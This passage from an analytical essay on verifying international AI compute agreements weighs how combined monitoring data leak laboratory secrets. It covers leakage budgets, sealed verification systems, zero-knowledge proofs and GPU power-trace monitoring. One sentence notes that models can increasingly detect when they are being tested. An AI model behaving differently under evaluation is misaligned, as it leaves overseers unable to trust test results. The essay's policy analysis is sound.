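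Baker and colleagues come closest to assessing combinations. They judged the confidentiality of each mechanism by asking what information it would transfer to the verifier, then treated the challenges of a whole layer as the combined challenges of its mechanisms. This method includes every known problem with the individual mechanisms, but it cannot reveal a problem that arises only when two of them operate together. When discussing cheating, they usually treat a regime as only as strong as its weakest part, but they add that this rule of thumb ignores small violations in several places that add up to a large one. They do not extend this point to small disclosures, which can also add up.

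Other lists rate readiness. Scher and Thiergart rate 37 "building blocks" by feasibility and development time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates mechanisms by feasibility, though it acknowledges that verification must provide evidence of compliance while protecting commercial and national security interests.

In the recent *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored whole treaties from 0 to 100. They used a database of 31 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access count most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means count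 least. START I, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the team published a tool that lets readers change them and see how the ranking shifts.

The score is meant to measure how thoroughly a treaty checks its members, not what those checks reveal. The way it counts mechanisms is still relevant, because a second meter on the same cable would presumably raise the count as much as a chip register would. Wan and colleagues conclude that oversight of AI is most feasible at low intensity, with more compliance mechanisms and less intrusive ones. They may well be right about what states will accept, but many mild measures could together expose more than one intrusive inspection, so their advice is not necessarily the cautious choice for a state with secrets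 to protect.

### A ranking that fails when measures combine

A small model with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose an observer wants to know the training compute of a run. It equals the energy the run used, multiplied by the number of operations the chips can perform per joule at full speed, multiplied by the utilisation, which here is the share of those operations that the run achieved. Because the three quantities multiply, their logarithms add:

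log₁₀(training compute) = E + C + U,

where E, C and U are the base-10 logarithms of the energy, the chip efficiency and the utilisation.

Before seeing any data, the observer has a rough estimate of E, C and U. The errors in these estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with standard deviations of 1.0 for E, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for U. On this scale, a standard deviation of 1.0 means the true value lies within a factor of 10 of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. For 0.4 the factor is 2.5, and for 0.1 it is 1.26.

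The squares of independent standard deviations, called variances, add up. The total is 1.00 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 1.17, which gives a standard deviation of 1.08 and a typical error of a factor of 12. For normal distributions, the leakage of an observation is

½ log₂(variance before ÷ variance after).

An exact energy reading removes 1.00 of the total variance of 1.17 and leaves 0.17, so it leaks ½ log₂(1.17 ÷ 0.17) = 1.39 bits. Learning the chip type, which reveals the efficiency, removes only 0.16 and leaves 1.01, so it leaks 0.11 bits. Learning both leaves a variance of 0.01 and leaks 3.44 bits.

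The verifier could also ask for a cooling record, which shows how much heat the cooling plant removed. Nearly all the electricity in a data centre turns into heat, so we can assume this record gives the same information as the energy reading.

| What the observer has | Separate leakages added up (bits) | Actual joint leakage (bits) | Typical error in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Factor of 12 |
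| Chip type | 0.11 | 0.11 | Factor of 10 |
| Energy reading | 1.39 | 1.39 | Factor of 2.6 |
| Cooling record | 1.39 | 1.39 | Factor of 2.6 |
| Energy reading and cooling record | 2.78 | 1.39 | Factor of 2.6 |
| Energy reading and chip type | 1.50 | 3.44 | Factor of 1.26 |
| All three | 2.89 | 3.44 | Factor of 1.26 |

Chip type ranks last of the three measures when each is used alone. But once the observer has the energy reading, chip type adds 2.04 bits, about nineteen times its separate score, because uncertainty about the chips was the main reason the reading was imprecise. A negotiator who added up the separate scores would think it safer to combine the energy reading with chip type than with the cooling record, but the combination with chip type leaks about two and a half times as much.

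The ranking also overstates how much some combinations reveal. The cooling record looks as sensitive as the energy reading, so a cautious laboratory might refuse to hand over both. But if the site is honest, a verifier who has the energy reading would learn nothing new from the cooling record, which would only help to catch an operator who had tampered with the meter.

These results depend on the three standard deviations. Suppose outsiders can already estimate the energy to within a factor of about 1.4 from satellite images and the announced dates of the run. The energy reading would then leak only 0.09 bits, while chip type would leak 1.30. This reverses their order even though the verifier has collected nothing else. A ranking that is right for a site in a country with few public records could therefore be wrong for one in Texas.

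Second, suppose the utilisation is as uncertain as the energy, with a typical error of a factor of 10. Chip type would then add only 0.11 bits after the energy reading, because the observer's estimate of the total would still be far off. The effect is large only when the combined measures cover nearly all of the uncertainty. This is plausible for training compute, since analysts often have a fair idea of utilisation. They can also be uncertain about chips, as Epoch AI's revision for the Wuhu data centre showed.

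The verifier would probably learn the chip type from shipping documents. Avellar and Grunewald reasonably rate checks of these documents "Not Invasive", since an auditor need not enter the building. But a check can expose a secret even if no one enters, and in this example the chip type is the most revealing fact.

### Adding evaluation scores and staffing declarations

An observer who knows a run's training compute can use evaluation scores to assess the laboratory's methods. If two models used the same compute and one scores clearly higher, its developer probably has better training methods or better data. Scher proposes a similar inference as a verification mechanism. Under an agreement that limits both compute and research, an unexplained improvement in test results would suggest that compute or research had advanced. If the verifier had already confirmed how much compute was used, research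 would be the likelier explanation. The same reasoning would also reveal the progress of an honest laboratory doing permitted research.

The evidence for this step is mixed. The curve fitted to the Llama 3 models worked for GPT-4.5 but would have failed for GPT-5, and Scher warns that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from the inputs used to build it. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that test scores can justify an investigation but are not enough to decide its outcome. A rival might therefore learn that a laboratory's methods had improved, but not by how much.

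Staffing declarations might then show where the improvement came from. Suppose a laboratory's scores rise while its compute stays flat, and its declarations show that its post-training team grew from 40 people to 80 six months earlier (both figures are invented). A rival would probably guess that post-training was responsible. This inference is conjecture, since nobody appears to have tested it and a team can also grow because of a reorganisation or a new product.

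Staffing data still deserve to be taken seriously, because some algorithmic research uses too little computing to show up in the power trace of a large site. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. About half of them needed less than eight H100-equivalents of computing to develop. The people running such small experiments would still appear in a headcount. A rival could learn from it which part of the field to look at, though not the idea itself.

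The evidence gets weaker with each step of the inference. Measurements on single chips and outside analysts' work support inferring compute from energy and chip type. Published models roughly support inferring the quality of the methods from compute and evaluation scores. No direct evidence supports the further step to particular teams. The uncertainty in the later steps is also much larger than a factor of 1.26. Evaluation scores and staffing data may therefore add less than the chip type did, although nobody has the figures to calculate how much.

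### Experiment cadence and Daley's feedback loop

A verifier could also infer timing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses an agreement between the United States and China much like the reference agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that an observer who sees enough attestations may learn the cadence of a laboratory's experiments, even if each attestation gives only totals. Combined with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip shipments, the attestations could indicate when a laboratory will finish a model or how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power.

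Suppose a site's chips report each week what share of their time went on training. The share is usually about 30%, but three times in a year it rises to 80% for eight weeks, and the laboratory releases a model about ten weeks after each rise ends. (These figures are invented.) One weekly figure would be almost useless to a rival, but with a year of them and the public release dates, the rival could predict the next release about ten weeks ahead and time its own product to match.

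Daley reports no experiment and says only that such inferences may be possible. The arithmetic is easy, but real laboratories may not be regular enough for the inferences to work. If a laboratory overlaps its runs or trains at several sites at once, its totals would be much harder to interpret. Daley adds that the monitored party has to consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with better tools in the future. The experiment with research agents' web searches supports this concern.

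He then argues that fear of such inferences can make an agreement harder to reach even as monitoring technology improves. The monitored party restricts the data it will provide because it fears what they would reveal in combination, so the verifier is less sure that the party is complying. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs cite this doubt and insist on a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which makes the monitored party more fearful. Better AI analysis can recover some of the lost assurance from limited data, but it also makes the limits of what could be inferred harder to know, so the monitored party assumes the worst.

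The earlier model can show the first turn of this loop. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the verifier's best estimate for an honest site is 6 × 10²⁵. With the energy reading and the chip type, the typical range is 4.8 to 7.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the state withholds the chip type, the range widens to between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. The verifier can no longer clear the site and may ask to inspect it, which could expose far more than a register of chips. The loop starts easily here because the number that reassures the verifier is the same one the laboratory wants to hide. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate reassuring information from sensitive information, a property he calls filterability.

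For the political step, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was true, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, then argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. This is good evidence that doubt can lead to higher demands, but weaker evidence for the whole loop, because it does not show a state holding back data for fear of what others could infer by combining it, and then facing larger demands as a result.

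The loop can also end before talks collapse. In the 1987 missile treaty, both sides settled for narrower access. Daley assumes that both states want an agreement and proposes ways to slow the loop. He does not claim that the loop always prevents an agreement.

A per-measure ranking could start the loop. Negotiators who trusted the ranking in the example might agree to a chip register as a minor concession. If the laboratories later found that the register exposed their training compute, their government would probably try to withdraw the concession, and the other side could reasonably suspect that the government had something to hide.

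### When a simple ranking is good enough

Ranking single measures is practical because people can understand and trade them. Daley opens his article with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from technical experts, and leaders could argue about them without knowing any seismology. They would find it much harder to argue about the joint leakage of nine measures in bits. But a simple number was not enough to produce agreement. The two sides never settled on one, other disagreements remained, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

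A ranking is also right when one measure reveals far more than the others. If the verifier could read the laboratory's own training log, which gives the compute to within about 2%, the log alone would leak 6.8 bits in the model above. That is about twice as much as the energy reading, cooling record and chip type together, so the laboratory would be right to protect its logs most strongly.

A ranking is also safe when each measure is a coarser version of the one before. A monthly electricity bill can be calculated from hourly readings, and hourly readings from a meter that records every second. The finer record therefore reveals at least as much about any secret, whatever other data the observer has.

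Measures of the same quantity with independent errors are nearly as easy to handle. The six estimates of power at the Abilene data centre are roughly of this kind. A negotiator who added up the separate scores of such measures might be too cautious, but the measures combined would not reveal more than that total.

Another argument for ranking measures singly is that it at least limits the dispute to a fixed list. Daley warns that in a dispute about verification, the advantage lies with whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement will fail. Someone who wanted to block an agreement could do the same with imaginable inferences from combined data, because there is always another combination to worry about. A state that refuses a measure on these grounds makes a claim as hard to test as the ones American agencies made in court.

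This is a good reason to demand calculations before accepting a claim about a combination, but it does not make the ranking accurate. Training compute is a product of several quantities, and each measure that an AI agreement would probably use supplies a different one. A meter gives the energy, shipment records give the type and number of chips, and a declaration gives the dates. Separate scores are least reliable for this kind of data.

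### What a ranking of sets would need

Ranking sets of measures instead of single ones is difficult because there are so many sets. Scher's 28 mechanisms form 378 pairs, 3,276 groups of three and about 268 million sets in all. Baker and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They kept two verification tasks separate partly because merging them would have meant listing every pairing of mechanisms, which they thought needlessly long and complicated.

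Negotiators would not have to rank every set of measures, because they usually build an agreement by adding measures to a draft. At each stage they need only the marginal leakage of each remaining candidate, given the measures already in the draft. In the example, once the energy reading is in the draft, the cooling record scores 0 and the chip type 2.04. Covering all 28 mechanisms this way would take at most 406 calculations. The method can still miss a secret revealed only once a third or fourth measure is added, so an analyst would also have to look for the unknown quantities that each reading depends on.

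Each calculation must specify a secret, because the ranking of measures changes with the secret. For example, shipment records reveal far more about a country's total stock of chips than the meter at one site does. The calculation also requires an estimate of what the observer already knows, including from satellites and spies, which will differ between countries and change as new information becomes public. Finally, it requires data on how the readings relate to one another at real sites. Laboratories have these data but are unlikely to publish them, so someone both sides trust would have to do the work. Daley suggests joint tests by government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists, in short cycles that begin before the parties' positions become fixed. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that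 later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he thinks that pace would be too slow for AI.

Finally, the ranking would have to include what each set of measures can detect, because a ranking by leakage alone would always put using no measures first. In the example, the energy reading and chip type leak the most, but they also do the most to show whether a run crossed the threshold. A useful table would therefore give, for each set, the smallest undeclared run it could detect and how much it leaks about each secret the parties had named. Negotiators could then discard any set that leaked more than another without detecting more, and bargain over the rest.

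## Ways to limit what all the data reveal together

A ranking of sets would help negotiators avoid dangerous combinations, but a verifier sometimes needs a dangerous combination. To find out whether a run crossed the threshold, the verifier has to combine an energy reading with the chip type, and no other pair of measures in the earlier model revealed more. In such cases, the parties would have to limit what the verifier learns from the combination or who else learns it.

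### A leakage budget

A leakage budget limits the total information, in bits, that the verifier receives from one monitored party. An output with k possible values leaks at most log₂ k bits about any secret, and several outputs together leak at most the sum of their individual limits, even if they depend on one another. A yes-or-no answer to "did the site comply today?" therefore leaks at most 1 bit, and a year of daily answers leaks at most 365 bits.

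One yes-or-no answer a day can leak at most 365 bits a year. The answers will usually leak much less, because an expected answer carries little information. Suppose each day's answer has an independent 1% chance of being "no". A "yes" then carries 0.0145 bits and a "no" carries 6.6 bits, for an average of 0.081 bits a day, or about 29.5 bits a year. This figure depends on the 1% estimate being accurate. A verifier that could choose each day's question might pick ones where both answers were equally likely, which would bring the total back to 365 bits.

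The table applies the safer method, which counts possible values, to one site's outputs over a year. The reporting rules are invented.

| Output | Number per year | Most that each can leak | Limit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily yes-or-no verdict | 365 | 1 bit | 365 bits |
| Number of chips, rounded to one of 128 values | 4 | 7 bits | 28 bits |
| Evaluation score in whole per cent | 12 | 6.7 bits | 80 bits |
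| Power reading twice a second, with 1,000 possible values | 63 million | 10 bits | 630 million bits |

The first three outputs can leak at most 473 bits together. The limit for the meter's raw readings is more than a million times higher, so no useful budget could include them. The readings would actually leak far less about any one secret, but nobody could prove how much less without a reliable model of the site.

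Even a budget of 473 bits can reveal too much. Suppose the verifier knows that a run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and may ask each day whether it exceeded a figure of the verifier's choosing. Each answer can halve the range on a logarithmic scale, so after seven days the verifier knows the training compute to within 2%. A budget limits how much the verifier learns but not what it learns about, so the agreement would also have to fix the questions. If an answer could arrive in any of 24 hours, its timing could carry another 4.6 bits. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitored party should check both the content and the quantity of whatever leaves a verification device.

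The budget cannot be zero, because a verdict that leaked nothing would not show whether a site was honest or cheating. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum in a different setting, checking whether a person wrote a text. Suppose true and false claims are equally likely, true claims always pass, and false ones pass with probability α. Each decision must then leak at least 1 − h(α/2) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer whose probability of yes is p. For the paper's system, α is 5.8%, so the minimum is about 0.81 bits per decision, and the system leaks 1 bit.

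Differential privacy, which hides individuals in a crowd, also has a budget, ε, but it suits a single laboratory badly because the verifier needs to learn about the record that the method hides. If the laboratory's whole history counts as one record, an alarm can be at most e^ε times as likely when the laboratory cheats as when it complies. With an ε of 1 and false alarms for 1% of honest laboratories, the alarm would catch at most 2.7% of cheats. To catch 90% of them, e^ε must be at least 90, so ε must be at least 4.5. But an ε of 4.5 would also allow an observer who was 50% sure of any other fact in the record, such as the model's architecture, to become as much as 98.9% sure. The same ε applies to every fact in the record, so the parties cannot relax the guarantee for compliance alone.

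Some variants of differential privacy, such as the Pufferfish framework of Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, let a designer specify which facts to protect. However, their guarantees do not always add up across releases, so they may not support a privacy budget. Ordinary differential privacy could still help with statistics about many laboratories, or protect individual users in a laboratory's logs.

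### Sealed systems that release a verdict

The verifier does not have to see the meter readings if a machine can analyse them and release only the result. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can examine a program beforehand and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond what the job requires.

Some commercial chips already have a feature for this, called confidential computing. Several parties encrypt their data so that only an agreed program can read them. The hardware runs the program, and a digital signature confirms where the result came from. The nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have demonstrated the method, each keeping its data from the others. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a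 great power. The security record supports his caution. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related hardware security.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a two-part scheme for rival states. Special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres would record what the chips did, and a separate data centre that both sides had verified would check the records. The researchers think this could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable within a few years, if states made a serious effort.

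Cryptographic hashes would connect the two parts. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Nobody can practically find a second file with the same fingerprint, so a laboratory that has handed over the hash cannot later substitute another file. Suppose the hardware at a laboratory hashes its log on 3 March and gives the hash to the verifier, while the laboratory keeps the log. In June the verifier picks 3 March at random. The laboratory brings the log to the neutral data centre, where a program hashes it again to check that it is the original. The program then compares the log with that day's power readings, the chip register and the laboratory's declaration, and reports only whether they agree.

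A hash can reveal a secret if the file has few possible contents. If the file contained only the number of chips at a site, the verifier could hash every number up to a million in about a second and look for a match. To prevent this, the laboratory has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Baker and colleagues describe how two hostile states could share such a building. The verifier would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results. The monitored party would control everything around them, so that information could enter easily but little could leave. It would search people leaving for storage devices, monitor the screens, and perhaps enclose the room in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A bribed guard could still defeat these precautions, but laboratories already run that risk in their own data centres.

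Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a version that engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps, devices on the cables inside a facility, would capture what passes between machines and send the verifier only signed hashes. Confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. When the verifier challenges a random sample of the hashes, the monitored party would enter the original data into an evaluation room with no outside connection. The room would then produce a disclosure in an agreed format. The monitored party would also receive a copy of everything the taps sent, so it could recalculate the hashes and would notice if a tap had sent anything else.

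Random sampling keeps most of the data out of the evaluation room. Suppose a cheat needs to run hidden work in 300 separate hours, the verifier checks a random 1% of all hours, and evaluation would detect the hidden work in any hour checked. The chance of catching the cheat is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya argues that sampling suits states that want to remain in an agreement, because they cannot risk being caught even once.

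The design is a draft that Cankaya published to invite criticism, and nobody appears to have tested the whole system. A faulty chip may also cause a mismatch between hashes, so the parties would need a procedure for disclosing more data in steps until they found the cause. An honest laboratory with a faulty chip would therefore reveal more than the budget for verdicts accounts for.

Sealed systems also cover only part of what a verifier needs to know. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but this would not help find a second cluster that the state has hidden. The search for hidden clusters depends on shipment records, satellite images and intelligence. If the verifier collects these in readable form, it can still combine them with one another and with the verdicts.

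### What warhead inspections show about repeated measurements

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the container holds a real one. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, which takes the measurement inside a sealed box and shows only a green or a red light. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at the Los Alamos laboratory. It checked six properties of a plutonium object, including whether its mass exceeded a threshold. No treaty appears to have used one. The host has to be sure that the box contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors have to be sure that it hasn't been rigged to show green regardless of the measurement.

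One green light leaks at most 1 bit, but repeated tests can reveal much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the threshold is 4 kg, the object contains 4.2 kg, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. The light will be green in about 84% of tests. If inspectors repeat the test 400 times and count the green lights, they can estimate the mass to within about 15 grams. If the object contains 5 kg, nearly every test will be green, and after 400 tests inspectors will know only that the mass is above roughly 4.5 kg.

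A sealed, noisy check on training compute would have the same weakness if the verifier could repeat it on a run just below the threshold. To prevent this, the system could store its first answer about each run and return it every time. The parties could also limit the number of tests, or the laboratory could keep its runs well away from the threshold.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without measuring its design, so there are no design data to hide. The inspectors start with one warhead they believe is genuine, called the template. The host secretly preloads two arrays of neutron detectors, giving each detector a count equal to a fixed total minus what a genuine warhead would add. Neutrons then pass through the template into one array and through the inspected object into the other. If the object matches the template,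 every detector shows the fixed total, whatever the design. The inspectors choose at random which array is used for the template and which for the object, so a host who tailored one array to a fake would have an even chance of exposure each time and about one chance in a thousand of going undetected through ten rounds.

Repeating this test on a perfect match reveals nothing about the design, but real warheads differ slightly from one another, and repeated tests can reveal those differences. Suppose the fixed total is 5,000 counts, with random variation of about 71, and a small manufacturing difference changes one detector's count by 25. A single test would not show the difference. After 100 tests, the random variation in the average falls to about 7 counts, small enough for the difference to be detected. Glaser and his colleagues later tested the idea on metal cubes, but not on warheads.

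### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the guarded building. The laboratory would first commit to its model's weights, for example by publishing their hash. The verifier would then choose test inputs, and the laboratory would prove that the committed weights produce the score it reports, without revealing the weights. Cankaya treats such proofs as a second option if they mature.

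*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that many existing proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture. The observer in the earlier training-cadence example could use the architecture to work out the parameter count they lacked. Newer systems can also hide the architecture of some models, such as certain image-recognition networks, but according to the survey, stronger privacy usually means the proof takes more computation.

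The amount of computation required is already the main obstacle. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the whole training process of a large language model too computationally demanding to be practical, so their system proves properties of the finished model instead. For the operations it covers, the system took 41 to 59 seconds on a 512-token passage for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take nearly three hours per passage. The method also does not show how much compute the training used, which is what the reference agreement limits.

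A more basic restriction applies when a check depends on something outside the computation, such as a human judgement or a laboratory experiment. For example, biologists might have to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no general method can keep the underlying data secret in such cases.

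The argument uses a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each outside test. The laboratory claims to know a row that passes every test. A dishonest laboratory could pick a row at random, invent passing results for it and send exactly the messages an honest one would send. The verifier can expose this only by running a test on that row, so it must know which row it is. A verifier that can catch the lie can therefore also learn the secret. The proof assumes that the test results are random and unrelated. Results from real experiments are not, but a general method would also have to work for results that are.

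If the experts sign their answers cryptographically, the laboratory can prove that it holds valid signatures on passing results without showing the results or the data behind them. But the experts still see the data, and both sides have to trust them to sign only genuine answers. Two rival states would find it hard to agree on such people. Checks that a computer can complete by itself, such as adding up operations or marking a multiple-choice test, avoid this difficulty because they don't need experts.

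### Custody, retention, coarser reports and control by the originator

Governments could also use rules about people and files, which need no new technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "low-tech path" in which companies vet auditors and divide the sensitive information among them. In the earlier model, a body with only the energy readings or only the chip register would know far less about a run's training compute than a body with both.

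The threshold check, however, needs data from both bodies. They could send their data to a sealed system, or one could answer narrow questions from the other. They could also split every file by the coin-toss method described earlier, so that neither body could read it alone. Dividing the data protects against one thief or one corrupt office, but not against a government with influence over both bodies. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, no such division would work, because the technical body has to pass everything to both the United States and China.

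Deleting data after a short period prevents long-term comparisons. A rival that sees a year of weekly training shares might recognise the rhythm of a laboratory's releases, as in the earlier example, but one that sees only the last eight weeks would not. But the verifier could no longer check a tip about something that happened last spring. The monitored party also cannot confirm that a foreign agency has deleted a file. Cankaya's design avoids this by leaving the originals with the monitored party and giving the verifier only hashes. Scher discusses a simpler version, in which organisations keep records and submit selected ones on request. He expects organisations to accept this more readily than on-site auditors, but considers it weaker evidence of compliance.

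Coarser reporting replaces exact figures with ranges. If a state reports each site's chips as one of four size bands, each report leaks at most 2 bits, compared with about 17 for an exact number up to 130,000. A change of band can reveal more. When a growing site moves into the band that starts at 50,000, the verifier learns that the site had about 50,000 chips that quarter. Exact totals can also reveal what the ranges hide. If the state publishes its national total and the exact figures for every site but one, subtraction gives the figure for the last one. Some checks cannot work with coarse data. The test for the rhythm of a training run, for example, needed at least two power readings a second.

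Under originator control, which American intelligence agencies use for some classified reports, a recipient needs the originator's permission to pass a document on or to extract material from it. The rule works well for copies but poorly for inferences, because an analyst who has read documents from three sources may reach a conclusion that appears in none of them. If the rule does not cover her conclusion, it does not address the mosaic effect. If it does, each source can veto the conclusion, and one of them may be the monitored party, which could block a finding that it had cheated. An agreement could exempt findings of non-compliance from the veto, though states would probably argue about which findings qualified.

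### Testing by assembly

All these limits depend on someone having anticipated which secrets need protecting and how the data could be combined to reveal them. An experiment like the one suggested earlier tests directly what the combined data reveal. A team with security clearance receives everything the regime would release over a year, together with public sources, and tries to infer the laboratory's secrets. A second team tries to do the same with only the public sources, as a baseline. The organisers can then repeat the exercise, leaving out the data from a different measure each time, to find out which measure's data the first team needs to infer a secret.

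A state's own analysts could run this test on its data before it signs. But if the state then announced that the measures revealed too much, the other side would have little reason to believe it, just as judges had no way to test what American agencies claimed. Daley proposes that a cleared or jointly trusted panel handle the sensitive assessments, with threat models agreed beforehand by the parties, disclosed funding and independent replication. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. Daley intends it mainly to settle disputes about evasion, but it would also work for assessing leakage. He adds that the panel will not produce shared confidence unless the parties trust it to protect their information.

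Testing by assembly is better for rejecting a bad set of measures than for approving a good one. A team that succeeds proves that a leak exists, but failure proves much less. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and that figure applies only to analysts as good as those in the test. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws the same distinction for audits of language models, where finding no leak does not certify that there is none.

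Daley's requirement of filterability would give the team something definite to test. The verifier's channels must separate the compliance answer from everything else and let the monitored party check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He wants the technical body to specify what each mechanism can reveal beyond the compliance answer, and to test what leaks when someone repeats queries or merges the data with other sources. Copying the taps' output to the monitored party would meet part of the requirement. Daley says it is still conjecture that monitoring of advanced computing can meet all of it against a hostile state.

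He also mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show that a whole regime's outputs can be filtered. Results for separate tasks also don't show what their outputs reveal together.

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) addresses a related problem in lawsuits, where one side must hand over every relevant document and prove that it has withheld none. The proof generally requires disclosing some irrelevant documents too, and the paper's protocol keeps their number to a minimum. By analogy, a laboratory that hands over the records of every run above the threshold might also have to show its largest run below it, to prove that it applied the threshold correctly.

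### The price of less pooling

Most of these limits make cheating harder to detect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it idled, trained models or answered requests. A program that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training used one of five disguises. But the program had to learn from a recording that contained only permitted work. If the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the program could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. If a rule barred whoever held the current readings from also having the recording, the verifier would have nothing to compare the readings with.

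A laboratory might also have to reveal something to explain each false alarm. Kimpson's program, run as a continuous monitor, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, one monitor would raise about a thousand a year, though a single alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate.

Measurements by Kimpson and colleagues also support this. Re-running the declared work and reading the clock speed reduced the amount of undeclared computing that a power reading could miss by about two-thirds. Cankaya goes further and expects that totals alone, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, would not be enough to catch covert development. If so, the coarse reports that leak least would fail at the verifier's main task. The sealed systems that could replace them do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

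An agreement also cannot control what a state learns from other sources, and Daley notes that a cooperative regime's safeguards do not bind national intelligence services. If spies and satellites have already narrowed a secret to 64 possibilities, six more bits can be enough to identify it. A leakage budget still limits how much the regime adds to what a state already knows, provided the budget covers every output and counts leakage about the laboratory's complete record. Rules on custody, retention and originator control set no such limit, because a government that breaks or works around them has the readable data.

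The same difference matters for data that a verifier stores. Even with better analysis in ten years, a verifier could not extract more than 365 bits from 365 yes-or-no answers. Encrypted files offer less protection because a future computer might break the encryption, which supports Cankaya's choice to keep even encrypted data inside the facility. Raw power readings offer no protection. A verifier that promised to delete them could keep a copy and analyse it again whenever it obtained a missing fact, such as the type of chip, and the monitored party would probably never find out.
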